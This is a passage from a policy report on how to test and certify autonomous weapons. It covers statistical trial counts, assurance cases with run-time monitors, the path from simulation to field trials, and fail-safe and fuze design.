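For anything a team can count, a simple formula helps determine the number of trials needed. If the weapon fails in one trial with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 - p. If the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 - p)^n.

A clean record is convincing only if a bad weapon would be unlikely to achieve it. Suppose the team wants confidence C, such as 95 percent. It needs enough trials that a weapon with failure rate p would get through them all with a probability of at most 1 - C:

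(1 - p)^n ≤ 1 - C

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 - p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest number of trials:

n = ln(1 - C) / ln(1 - p)

Jose (2023) gives the same formula, which manufacturers call the success run theorem. For 95 percent confidence that fewer than one trial in 1,000 fails, ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) gives 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 trials without a failure. The calculator in the Python library reliability returns the same number. At 95 percent confidence, three divided by the failure rate p is a good approximation when p is low.

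| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

The 95 percent means that a weapon failing exactly one time in 1,000 would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. It is not the chance that a weapon that passed is safe, which also depends on how likely the weapon was to be safe before the test.

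A single failure ends the zero-failure test, but the team can plan a longer test that allows one. ReliaSoft, which makes reliability software, treats the zero-failure test as a special case of a binomial equation that allows for any number of failures. With one allowed, the team adds the chance of no failures to the chance of exactly one:

(1 - p)^n + np(1 - p)^(n - 1) ≤ 1 - C

For a limit of one failure in 1,000, allowing one failure during testing raises the requirement from 2,995 trials to about 4,740. The team should choose between the two tests in advance. If it stops at 2,995 trials when there are no failures and continues to 4,740 when there is one, a weapon that fails one time in 1,000 gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent.

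The rule can also exclude weapons that are well within the limit. A weapon that fails once in 10,000 trials, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. To be 95 percent sure of passing, a developer would need a weapon that fails about once in 58,000 trials.

### What a real programme can afford

Missile programmes fire far fewer test shots than this. The US Air Force's JASSM cruise missile succeeded in 15 of 16 test shots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *It's Official*, and a production contract depended on the result. The manufacturer told Defense Daily that a longer-range version, JASSM-ER, succeeded in 20 of 21 operational test flights. That is a 95 percent success rate, but with so few flights it rules out only failure rates above about 21 percent. Even if all 21 flights had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure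 rates above 13 percent.

Other programmes have less test data. FlightGlobal reports three tests of the AARGM-ER anti-radiation missile in fiscal 2025, one of which succeeded. The Army planned to field its Dark Eagle hypersonic missile in 2026, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, did not expect enough data to judge its effectiveness until operational testing ended in March 2027, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). DOT&E has also urged the Army to put more resources into the Precision Strike Missile so that its reliability testing can reach statistical confidence.

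All these shots tested whether a missile worked. Showing that a weapon rarely attacks the wrong target takes many more trials, because the acceptable failure rate is much lower. If each missile cost $1 million, 2,995 shots would cost about $3 billion and 29,956 about $30 billion.

A team can run many of its trials without destroying a weapon. It can fly a drone without a warhead past a friendly vehicle and record whether the software starts an attack. It can also carry a missile under an aircraft and record what the missile's seeker detects. DOT&E wants more of these captive-carry flights to check the computer models of the AARGM-ER missile. A few thousand target-recognition trials are therefore realistic for a cheap drone, but 30,000 would probably require simulation.

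Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot provide the evidence. Weapons are harder to test in one respect, because carmakers can test on the roads their customers will use.

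Outsiders will find such comparisons harder to make. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. That leaves outsiders more reliant on manufacturers' figures.

### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that trials are independent, test conditions resemble wartime conditions, and the software stays the same. In practice, all three assumptions are doubtful.

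Suppose a team flies 100 passes a day for 30 days at one range and records 3,000 successes. If the light, ground and target vehicles hardly change within a day, the software will tend to get all 100 passes right or all 100 wrong. The team then has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000, which is enough to rule out failure on more than about one day in ten.

Matching the conditions of war is harder still. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy actions that an autonomous system may meet could easily combine in billions to trillions of ways. The formula can still work with that many combinations if the tests are a random sample of them, just as a pollster can learn about a large country from a thousand people chosen at random. But nobody has a list of future battles to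 sample from. Sparrow and colleagues argue that statistical sampling will fail for this reason "even in the absence of an adversary".

Realistic testing remains difficult even for older kinds of weapon. DOT&E counts realistic imitations of enemy threats among the top five challenges in testing US missile defences. Troops also find new uses for their weapons. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews later learned to use against moving vehicles. A human crew can judge whether a new use is working, but an autonomous weapon may have to perform an untested task on its own.

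An enemy can push the failure rate above the one measured in trials by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks a civilian truck one time in 20 when the truck carries long pipes, which look like a rocket launcher, and one time in 10,000 otherwise. If 1 percent of the trucks in the trials carry pipes, the average failure rate is about 6 in 10,000, which meets a limit of one in 1,000. An enemy who discovers the weakness can send trucks with pipes wherever the drones fly, to waste their munitions or cause civilian deaths. The failure rate for those trucks is one in 20, more than 80 times the average in the trials.

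For this reason a test report should give the failure rate in the worst known conditions alongside the average. Sparrow and colleagues describe early work on software that searches for faults by concentrating on where a small change in the input produces a large change in behaviour. This is a good way to find faults, but testers cannot put the results into the zero-failure formula, which assumes that trials are chosen at random. Testers therefore need to choose the test conditions as carefully as the number of trials.

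Software changes cause a different problem because, on a strict reading, every update resets the count to zero. A system that keeps learning in service changes even without an update. In the Department of Defense's example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches might learn to avoid brown surfaces, and testers would then need to check how it behaves on other brown ground.

Testers can still make some use of earlier results. They can plot major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over successive versions and estimate when the system will be good enough, although most models for doing this ignore changes in the environment. They can also use Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with an estimate based on earlier evidence. If the team judged its earlier tests and simulations to be worth 2,000 failure-free trials, it would need about 1,000 new ones to reach the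 2,995. This is justified only if the earlier evidence deserves that much credit. A simulation without smoke, for instance, provides no evidence of how the system performs in smoke.

### Where to set the bar

Even with a perfectly measured failure rate, someone must still decide what rate is acceptable. One option is to require the weapon to do at least as well as a trained human. The Department of Defense recommends human performance as a baseline and suggests certifying systems task by task, much as people qualify in stages during training. Commanders already tolerate human error, so this baseline avoids holding a machine to a standard that no soldier could meet.

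A suitable human baseline may not exist, as the Department of Defense admits. For example, no sailor could do the Phalanx gun's job by hand. The department adds that some human standards depend on expert interpretation. Software that matches the human error rate can also do more harm than the people it replaces. If it makes ten times as many targeting decisions, it will make ten times as many mistakes, and a fleet running the same model can make many of them at once.

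Another option is to set a fixed maximum risk. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of weapons that contain explosives or propellants, which the military fields only after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below a limit, typically one in a million or one in 10 million. A limit set before testing starts will be harder to loosen when a programme falls behind. However, showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million failure-free trials, so officials have to rely mainly on analysis.

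A single limit also does not vary with the harm a failure could do. The version of Directive 3000.09 that Sparrow and colleagues quote in 2018 called for a "sufficient standard" of testing, stricter where a failure could do more harm, but gave no number. This sensibly sets a stricter standard for a bomber than for a jammer, but leaves officials to decide what is sufficient.

The remaining option is to weigh the risk against the harm of not having the weapon. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, made the general argument in November 2025 when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is strong. If a defensive gun would save 20 sailors a year and kill one person by mistake, refusing to field it because it exceeds a fixed limit would lead to more deaths.

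But the benefit is often a guess by people who want the weapon, and the civilians who bear much of the risk may get none of the benefit. Officials also cannot weigh a risk that nobody has measured. If 21 trials cannot rule out a failure rate as high as one in five, the gun might kill more people than it saves. This approach therefore needs good test data as much as the others do.

The Pentagon has been cutting DOT&E, the office that checks such data. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, though staffing was back up to 45 by September. The office oversaw 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later, partly because some had finished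 testing or ended. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route. Its staff also reported gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which matters for any weapon that must work under jamming. The auditors found a greater risk of undocumented faults, but no confirmed case of one reaching troops.

Officials can combine these approaches by setting a fixed limit on unintended engagements, using human performance to help choose that limit, and considering military benefit only for weapons that stay below it. A commander's desire for a promising weapon would then not be enough to exempt it from the limit.

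### Building an assurance case

When trials alone cannot show that a weapon meets its limit, developers can write an assurance case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Department of Defense describes a structure in which developers break a main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. They explain how the evidence supports each claim, then list and answer "defeaters", or reasons the claim might be false.

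A case for the drone might rely on a run-time monitor, a simple, separately checked component that can override the complex software. The monitor would block an attack on any vehicle that sends a friendly radio signal.

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Inside its operating envelope, the drone attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the friendly vehicles it encounters |
| Smaller claim about recognition | The software mistakes fewer than 1 in 100 friendly vehicles for enemy ones |
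| Smaller claim about the monitor | When the software makes that mistake, the monitor fails to block the attack less than 1 time in 100 |
| Argument | An attack requires both failures, and 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 |
| Evidence | Trials of the software and the monitor, and an analysis of the monitor's code |
| Defeater | Jamming may silence the friendly signal in the same places where smoke confuses the software |

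To test the monitor, the team gives the drone wrong identifications and counts how many attacks the monitor fails to stop. If the team splits the 5 percent of allowable doubt equally between the two smaller claims, each needs 368 failure-free trials, or 736 in total. Testing the main claim directly would take 29,956. Because the monitor follows fixed rules, engineers can also check its code in ways that would reveal little about a trained model.

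The team can rely on this saving only if it answers the defeater. If smoke and jamming occur together near the front, and the monitor fails one time in ten under those conditions, the drone could attack one friendly vehicle in 1,000. The 736 trials would not reveal this if the team ran them with a clear radio signal. The team could repeat the monitor trials under jamming, or redesign the monitor to block every attack when it cannot receive signals.

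The Department of Defense accepts weaker evidence for certification when a system has a validated monitor. That is reasonable for the hazards the monitor covers. But a monitor that detects friendly radios does not protect a civilian bus, so showing that the system is safe for civilians would require other evidence.

Assurance cases take a lot of work and become intricate for complex systems. The Department of Defense also acknowledges that overall confidence is hard to calculate when a case mixes trial results with expert judgment. Developers write the case to win approval, so they have little incentive to look for defeaters, which are reasons its claims might be false. The official who accepts the remaining risk should therefore have an independent team search for defeaters the developers missed.

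## Running the tests, from simulation to field trials

The evidence for an assurance case comes from a series of tests that starts in computer simulation and ends with troops in the field. No single test is both repeatable enough and realistic enough to rely on alone. A simulator can run a million encounters only because its programmers simplified the world, and a field exercise, though far more realistic, may produce only a few dozen.

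The Department of Defense explains how to combine the two in its advisory September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems. A team starts with one component, such as a camera and the software that detects targets in its images. It runs a large batch of cheap tests, sets aside the conditions in which the component clearly works or fails, and uses expensive tests for the rest. If the expensive results match the cheap ones, the team adds more components or harder conditions and starts again. If they don't match, the simulation usually contains a bad model or assumption, so the team fixes it and reruns the batch. A campaign therefore repeats its early stages many times. The department lets each programme decide what a system must achieve before it moves on.

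### Why these systems are hard to test

The guidebook lists 29 test methods for 15 challenges, many of which arise because there is no operator. Testers of a crewed vehicle can assume that a trained driver will notice a blocked road and respond sensibly. With an autonomous vehicle, they have to test each step from noticing to acting, then test the steps together. A planner that works well with clean data may fail when a real sensor gives it noisy or late data.

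Testing problems often start with the written requirement. In the department's example, engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. If they write that the arm shall not touch objects and shall grasp the tool, no arm can do both. If they list the objects to avoid, the arm may hit one that is missing from the list. If they leave out the behaviour because it is too vague to test, the designer doesn't know what to build. A rule that a drone must "avoid civilians" has the same problem. Because of such problems, the department wants testers involved when officials write the requirements.

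Testers may also lack information. Manufacturers sometimes refuse to share data they consider proprietary, and enemies hide their tactics. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) warns of "hidden AI", meaning components that use AI without testers or users knowing. It recommends contracts that require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new safety concerns.

### Checking the data and the model

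The first tests use only the model and its data, without a weapon. The department recommends dividing the data into three sets. Developers train the model on one, adjust its settings with another, and measure its performance on a test set that they have not used for either purpose.

Training and test data have to be divided by whole situations as well as by image. Suppose a team shuffles 10,000 images from 20 flights and then splits them. Images taken a second apart will end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model will score well on scenes it has practically seen before. The team can avoid this by reserving all the images from some flights for the test set.

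A single accuracy score can also mislead. If the test set has 950 enemy vehicles and 50 friendly ones, a model that labels everything as an enemy is 95 percent accurate. The team needs separate error rates for friendly and enemy vehicles, broken down by conditions such as light and weather. It should also check which features the model responds to. The department describes a vision system that might stop a car whenever it sees a certain shade of red, regardless of shape. Testers can look for this by showing the system both red objects that are not stop signs and stop signs with faded paint.

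These checks are quick and can rule out a bad model early, but they can't show what happens when the model's output steers a drone and so changes what the camera sees next. Before moving on, a team could reasonably require the model to stay within its limit for each kind of error, in every condition the team has listed, on data its developers have never had access to.

### Choosing the test cases

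Next the team needs a list of conditions to test. If it picks five conditions for its drone and four levels of each, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A simulator can run them all, but live flights at ten a day would take more than three months.

An orthogonal array is a set of runs in which every pair of levels occurs equally often. For five conditions at four levels, 16 runs are enough:

| Run | Light | Ground | Air | Radio link | Target's surroundings |
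|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Sand | Clear | Good | Open |
| 2 | Day | Snow | Rain | Intermittent | Civilian traffic |
| 3 | Day | Mud | Fog | Jammed | Netting |
| 4 | Day | Forest | Smoke | Delayed | Buildings |
| 5 | Dusk | Sand | Rain | Delayed | Netting |
| 6 | Dusk | Snow | Clear | Jammed | Buildings |
| 7 | Dusk | Mud | Smoke | Intermittent | Open |
| 8 | Dusk | Forest | Fog | Good | Civilian traffic |
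| 9 | Night | Sand | Fog | Intermittent | Buildings |
| 10 | Night | Snow | Smoke | Good | Netting |
| 11 | Night | Mud | Clear | Delayed | Civilian traffic |
| 12 | Night | Forest | Rain | Jammed | Open |
| 13 | Dawn | Sand | Smoke | Jammed | Civilian traffic |
| 14 | Dawn | Snow | Fog | Delayed | Open |
| 15 | Dawn | Mud | Rain | Good | Buildings |
| 16 | Dawn | Forest | Clear | Intermittent | Netting |

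Jamming, for example, occurs once with each kind of light, ground, air and surroundings. Five conditions form ten pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, which makes 160 in total. Each run covers ten of these, so covering them all takes at least 16 runs. The reduction in runs grows with the number of conditions. Testing every possible combination of twenty conditions with four levels each would take about 1.1 trillion runs, but 64 runs can cover every pairwise combination.

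The array misses most faults that occur only when three conditions combine, because its 16 runs cover just 160 of the 640 combinations of three levels. Suppose the drone attacks a friendly vehicle only when dusk dims the picture, smoke blurs it and jamming blocks the signal that identifies the vehicle as friendly. The array includes each pair of these conditions but never all three together, so the drone could pass all 16 runs. Covering every combination of three levels would take 64 runs, and covering every combination of four would take 256.

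Even a combination in the array gets only one run. If the drone fails under that combination one time in ten, a single run will miss the fault nine times out of ten. The array spreads a small number of expensive flights well, but testers can learn little from it about failure rates, and it can't include a condition that nobody listed.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Simulation makes it practical to look for faults that the array misses. The department describes simulators that run faster than real time and can test a system in trillions of scenarios. With only five conditions at four levels each, the team can run all 1,024 combinations many times. But smoke, for example, varies in density, direction and colour, and no simulator can try every possible value of every condition.

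An adaptive search uses the results of each batch of simulations to choose the next. The team starts with runs spread widely across the conditions and fits a simple statistical model to the results. The team then runs more simulations where the results change quickly and refits the model, repeating this until the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions no longer moves much.

Suppose the drone recognises a friendly vehicle when the smoke density is 0 and fails when it is 100. Testing every whole number in between would take 99 runs. A search that tries 50, then 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keeps halving the gap finds the boundary to within one unit in seven runs. The department lists several tools for such searches, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool for uncrewed vehicles.

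A search works better when it records how close the drone came to failing. For the fault that needs dusk, smoke and jamming, a search that records only whether the drone attacked treats every run without jamming as equally safe. A search that also records the drone's confidence that the friendly vehicle is an enemy will detect that confidence rising as the smoke thickens at dusk, and can then try jamming in those conditions. Some faults give no warning, so the department also recommends automatic randomisation, in which software varies the weather, terrain, sensor noise and other settings. This can produce situations that no tester would think of, although a person still sets the range for each setting.

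Engineers can use simulation to find a failure and repeat it as often as they need to understand it. But simulation can't show that the same failure would happen outside the simulator, or that the simulator reproduces every failure that could happen there. Before moving beyond simulation, the team should fix each dangerous failure it found or exclude the conditions that caused it from the operating envelope. It should also choose the simulated results that most need a live check.

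### Checking the simulator

Only live results can show whether a simulator is accurate. DOT&E says developers must combine digital models with live data to validate and update the models. A team does this by flying some of the conditions it has simulated and comparing the live results with the simulated ones.

The Department of Defense advises comparing the spread of the results as well as the average. A simulator can match the average from live trials and still understate how often the system fails. Suppose the drone has to recognise a friendly vehicle at least 280 metres away to call off an attack in time. It does so at 400 metres on average in both simulated and live smoke, but the standard deviation is 40 metres in simulation and 80 metres in the live trials. If the distances follow a bell curve, the simulated drone is too late about once in 740 passes and the real one about once in 15.

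Comparing distances also takes fewer flights than comparing failures, because every flight yields a distance and very few yield a failure. The team should withhold some live results from the people who adjust the simulator. Otherwise they can tune it to match every past flight, and it may still be wrong about the next one.

An error in the simulator carries straight through to the verdict. A weapon's overall failure rate, P, is the average of its failure rates in different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

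P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is the share of encounters that happen in one condition, and each p is the failure rate in that condition. If the simulator's estimate of one p is off, P is off by that error multiplied by the matching w.

Suppose the limit is one wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters, and the drone makes 400 in a million simulated encounters. That is 4 in 10,000, well below the limit of 10, and with so many runs the statistical uncertainty is only about 10 percent either way. Smoke is present in 5 percent of the encounters, and the simulated drone makes 23 wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters with smoke and 3 per 10,000 without it. But real smoke is thicker, and in it the drone makes 200 per 10,000. The true overall rate is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 200, or nearly 13 per 10,000, so the drone should have failed the test. Another million simulated encounters would not reveal this, because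 they would contain the same thin smoke.

The team can fix the problem by running its live trials in smoke. If the team trusts the simulation's results for all other conditions, the drone can fail in up to 143 of every 10,000 passes through smoke and still meet the overall limit. Ruling out a higher rate with 95 percent confidence would take 208 live passes through smoke without a failure, whereas testing the whole claim live would take 2,995. The smaller number is enough only if the simulator is right about everything else and smoke is present in no more than 5 percent of encounters, though it could easily be more common on a battlefield.

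Simulators also have technical faults. The department notes that Unity and Unreal Engine, two commercial packages, handle rotation differently, which makes it harder to connect simulations built on them. It prefers government-owned simulators, so that the company selling the weapon does not also control the main evidence for it.

### Hardware in the laboratory

In a fast simulation, software can take as long as it needs to decide. To test whether it decides in time, the team runs the same software in the laboratory on the drone's own processor, memory and network, while a simulator feeds it sensor data at normal speed. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 15 metres during a half-second delay, which may take it past the last point where an abort would work.

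Testers can also introduce faults safely in the laboratory. They can disconnect a sensor, fill the memory, delay a message or feed the software an impossible value, then check whether it recovers or fails safely. Many of these tests come from the hazard list. The YFQ-42A, for example, crashed after its autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight, so an obvious test is to give the software a wrong weight and see whether any part of the system rejects it.

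A laboratory can't fully reproduce vibration, wind or a real radio environment, and the sensor data is still simulated. Before outdoor tests begin, the system should meet its time limits under the heaviest computing load the team can create, and every injected fault should lead to the response the designers intended. The team also needs to know that its method of recovering the test vehicle works, because it will rely on that method outdoors.

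### Testing the operator and the machine together

The same laboratory equipment lets the team bring in operators before anything flies. Operators sit at realistic controls while the software runs on its real processor in a simulated mission. The department recommends measuring how well operators perceive what is happening, understand it and predict what the machine will do next, and how these abilities change with stress, workload and fatigue. It advises against relying on questionnaires about how much operators liked the system.

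The right test depends on the operator's job. If a person approves each target, the team tests whether the display gives that person enough information to reject a bad one. If a person supervises, the team tests whether the machine raises an alarm in time and whether the person responds. If nobody supervises, the team tests whether the machine stays within the commander's instructions. One system may switch between all three arrangements during a mission, so the team also has to test the handovers, including cases where the operator who should take over is absent.

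A test team can check directly whether operators catch errors by planting wrong targets among the right ones and counting how many the operators reject. People may search harder when errors are common, so the planted errors should be about as rare as real ones. If one target in 200 is wrong, testing operators on 30 wrong targets requires 6,000 targets, or 20 working days for an analyst who reviews 300 a day. A team in a hurry will be tempted to plant more errors, which may make the operators look more alert than they will be in war.

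### Supervised trials on a range

On a test range, the team controls what the system encounters and can stop a trial that goes wrong. The department suggests testing new software in a cheaper or better-understood aircraft first. A team might progress from a foam hobby plane to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to the X-62A, a modified fighter, and only then to the aircraft it wrote the software for. The cheaper aircraft limit the cost of a crash, but they turn, climb and carry sensors differently from the final one, so some results won't transfer.

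Testers can also mix real and simulated objects. For example, a real drone can fly over an empty range while its software receives data about simulated missiles or simulated friendly vehicles. Testers can then test a near miss with a friendly patrol without sending one out, but this doesn't test whether the drone's camera would have detected the patrol.

AI dogfighting software from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in simulation but did not perform the same way in a real aircraft. DARPA tested it in the X-62A with an experienced test pilot aboard who could switch it off. Many of the novel manoeuvres that had excited the developers led test pilots to do so, according to Josh Wallin of CNAS in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

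The pilots' reaction shows that the simulation had failed to account for what a person in the aircraft would accept, though it doesn't prove that the manoeuvres were dangerous. Wallin concludes that developers should involve operators much earlier. Switching the software off also ends a trial just as the software does something unusual, so the team gets the least data about the behaviour it understands least. Testers should count those trials separately, and engineers can replay them in the simulator to see what might have happened next.

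CNAS argues that test safety rules should account for the different risk to life when a vehicle has no crew. That could let teams test more freely. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) expects autonomous systems to create greater hazards on test ranges. Both can be right, because removing the crew doesn't protect people nearby. In the Navy's 2025 accident with a drone vessel under tow, the captain of the support boat ended up in the water. A run-time monitor on board can protect bystanders and save the vehicle for another trial.

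Range trials provide good evidence about how a system performs in the conditions the team arranged, but little about how it would perform against an enemy who is trying to win. Before ordinary troops take over, live results should match the simulator's wherever the team has compared them, and the team should be able to explain every intervention by a safety pilot or monitor.

### Preparing a neural network to fly

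The Department of Defense reports one case in which a team looked for problems just before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. Experts then applied STPA, which examines how each command could become unsafe. Bowers and Thomas described this work in 2023.

They found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. For example, the software could give commands on several axes at once, such as roll and pitch, in ways that might be dangerous, and the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate. Some procedures for handing control between the software and a human were also ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe might itself have been unsafe.

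This is stronger evidence for STPA than a study of an old accident, because the experts didn't know what would go wrong. But nobody knows how many of the 50 issues would have caused an accident, and the department acknowledges that the quality of STPA depends heavily on who does it. The experts may also have found issues simply because they were new to the system. Still, the case is a good reason to check the handovers one last time before an aircraft flies, since the mandatory processes had missed so many problems.

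### Ordinary troops against an opposing team

In the last stage, the troops who will use the system test it in a realistic exercise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs these operational tests. Unlike the engineers, ordinary troops don't know which buttons to avoid, so this stage can reveal confusing displays, poor training and uses that the designers never considered. The system also operates near other vehicles, radios and drones, some of which may interfere with it.

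An opposing team plays the enemy and may try to block the system's communications, send it false information or disguise the objects its sensors detect. The Department of Defense considers autonomous systems especially vulnerable to these methods. Many rely on data links, small changes to an input can fool a learned model, and there may be no operator to notice anything odd. The department recommends testing threats both singly and in combination, since a system may cope with a lost link or a false target but not with both at once.

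The trial should test missing information separately from false information. A drone that loses its link may detect the loss and hold fire, but one that receives a false position may carry on as if the position were correct. A single score for performance "under electronic attack" would combine these two results and hide the more dangerous one. Testers should also record how long the system takes to detect the problem and what it does in the meantime.

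Testers face a difficult choice about how much freedom to give the opposing team. Making its commander follow a script lets them repeat each situation and compare results, while letting the commander do anything may expose a weakness that no scriptwriter imagined, though perhaps only once. A sensible campaign uses both approaches and reruns any surprise from the free exercise thousands of times in the simulator.

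An operational trial is the test closest to war, but it is too expensive to cover many situations, and the opposing team has to guess what a real enemy would do. A trial without failures supports fielding the system only for the missions and threats that the troops faced. If the trial exposes a new kind of failure, the team should return to the cheapest earlier stage that can reproduce it.

### Shortages of ranges, staff and tools

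Few American test teams could carry out this whole campaign properly today. In 2023, Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's test office had found no test range ready to test fully autonomous or AI systems realistically. Testers were using portable kits instead. In September 2025, the Department of Defense still described its test infrastructure as outdated and built for older kinds of systems. The department postponed its guidebook's planned chapter on available ranges and tools to a later addendum.

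The shortage of tools affects every stage of testing. The department says that simulators able to represent realistic operations are undeveloped or at an early stage, as is the equipment for testing safety and teamwork with people. Most existing tools are specific to one programme, so the next programme may have to build its own. CNAS wants the Pentagon to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, including shared models of the environment and of friendly and enemy forces. That would save money and allow more people to check each model. But an error in a shared model could affect test results for many weapons, so common tools would need more checking against live tests than private ones.

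Staff are hard to find because the work needs expertise in both weapons testing and AI. The department has experienced testers who know little about autonomy, and AI specialists who have never tested a weapon. DOT&E has called for more hiring and training in AI and software. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, told a CNAS audience that nobody tests better than the American military services, but that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI. He was thinking partly of software that changes every few days.

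The Pentagon is investing in faster networks, cloud computing and shared test facilities, and DOT&E has worked with developers of autonomous vessels to identify what their trials need. But in its report for fiscal 2025, DOT&E still found that deficiencies in test resources compromised the department's capacity to test and field effective weapons. If a team can't get time on a range with realistic jamming, it will have to simulate the conditions in which operators are most likely to lose contact with the weapon, and it will have no live results to check the simulation against.

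## Designing what the weapon does when something fails

No test campaign finds every fault, and a weapon that has passed all its trials can still lose its radio link or satellite signal in battle. Its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do when something fails. They first choose its safe state, then build the devices that put it there.

### Choosing the safe state

Ideally, a weapon can stay in its safe state for as long as necessary. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) apply this test to vehicles in general in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A car or a helicopter can stop somewhere harmless and stay there, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle because it can't stop in the air. Weapons are harder to keep safe this way, because a circling drone eventually runs out of power and its warhead is dangerous wherever it comes down.

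| Safe state | Armed drone | Ship's defensive gun | Undersea vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Prevents a wrong attack, but the drone still has to come down somewhere | Spares an airliner, but an incoming missile may hit the ship | Usually costs little |
| Loiter | Gives the link time to return while the battery drains | The nearest equivalent is to track targets without firing | Possible for a long time at low power |
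| Return | Saves the drone, but may bring a live warhead over friendly troops | Turns the barrel to a safe direction, which costs seconds if a missile appears | Position errors grow, because satellite signals don't reach it under water |
| Land or surface | May hand the enemy a working drone | Does not apply | On the surface both sides can find it, while on the seabed its owner may lose it |
| Disarm | Makes a crash less dangerous, but ends the attack | Protects a repair crew, but leaves the ship without the gun | Protects the people who recover it |
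| Self-destruct | Keeps the drone from the enemy, but debris falls on whoever is below | Endangers the ship's own sailors | Keeps the vehicle from the enemy, but endangers nearby vessels |

For the drone, holding fire is the natural first step, since the usual cost is that an enemy truck gets away. The gun is different. Suppose it loses the signal that identifies friendly aircraft just as something fast approaches the ship. If the object is a missile, firing saves ten sailors on average. If it is an airliner, firing kills 150 people. With p as the probability that it is a missile, firing costs fewer lives when

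10p > 150(1 - p)

This holds when p is above 150/160, or about 94 percent. Near a busy airport few objects would reach that level, so the gun should hold fire. Far out at sea, with other missiles already on their way, p might be 99 percent. Holding fire would then lead to 9.9 deaths on average and firing to 1.5, so a gun that always held fire after a fault would endanger its own ship.

It is often better to switch the gun to a reduced mode. The gun could then fire only after an operator approves each burst, while a second gun or a decoy helps with the defense. This works only if the operator has time to respond. Crews sometimes don't have time, which is why the Phalanx gun has an automatic mode.

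An undersea vehicle usually has more time than a drone to respond to a failure, but radio barely penetrates seawater, so the vehicle routinely loses contact. Lost contact may be the first sign of trouble for a drone, but it can't count as a failure for an undersea vehicle. The designer might instead have a missed rendezvous or a low battery trigger the fail-safe, and have the vehicle disarm before it surfaces.

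The right safe state also depends on which part has failed. A drone that has lost its navigation can't fly home, so "return" needs a fallback that works without navigation.

### Arming only after launch

A weapon should start in a safe state and leave it only after a real launch. The fuze, the component that sets off the warhead, controls this. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a US military briefing, First World War-era fuzes mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. Designers in the Second World War began to require two independent "environments" before a fuze could arm.

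An environment is a physical condition that the fuze can sense, such as the acceleration or spin of a shell leaving a gun. A dropped shell gets a jolt but doesn't spin, so it stays safe. The US fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, still follows this principle. The two conditions must be independent, so velocity and acceleration don't qualify as a pair, because one follows from the other.

Software makes independence easier to lose. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz*, a set of exercises on the standard, rejects a design in which the missile's guidance computer reports to the fuze that it has sensed ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds after a launch signal. One danger is that a single fault in the computer could produce this report while the missile is still under an aircraft's wing.

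A small quadcopter takes off so gently that a fuze might not be able to distinguish flight from a ride in a truck, so designers need other evidence of launch, such as airspeed or distance from the launch point. A reusable drone must also become safe again before it returns. *MIL-STD-1316E* requires electrical fuzes to lose their firing energy within 30 minutes of a failure or the end of their armed life. That may be fast enough for a missile lying in a field, but a drone can be back among its crew in five minutes, so it needs a faster way to disarm.

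An arming device keeps a warhead from exploding at launch, but it does not protect against hitting the wrong target, because a properly armed warhead will also explode if the drone hits a bus.

### Limits of place and time

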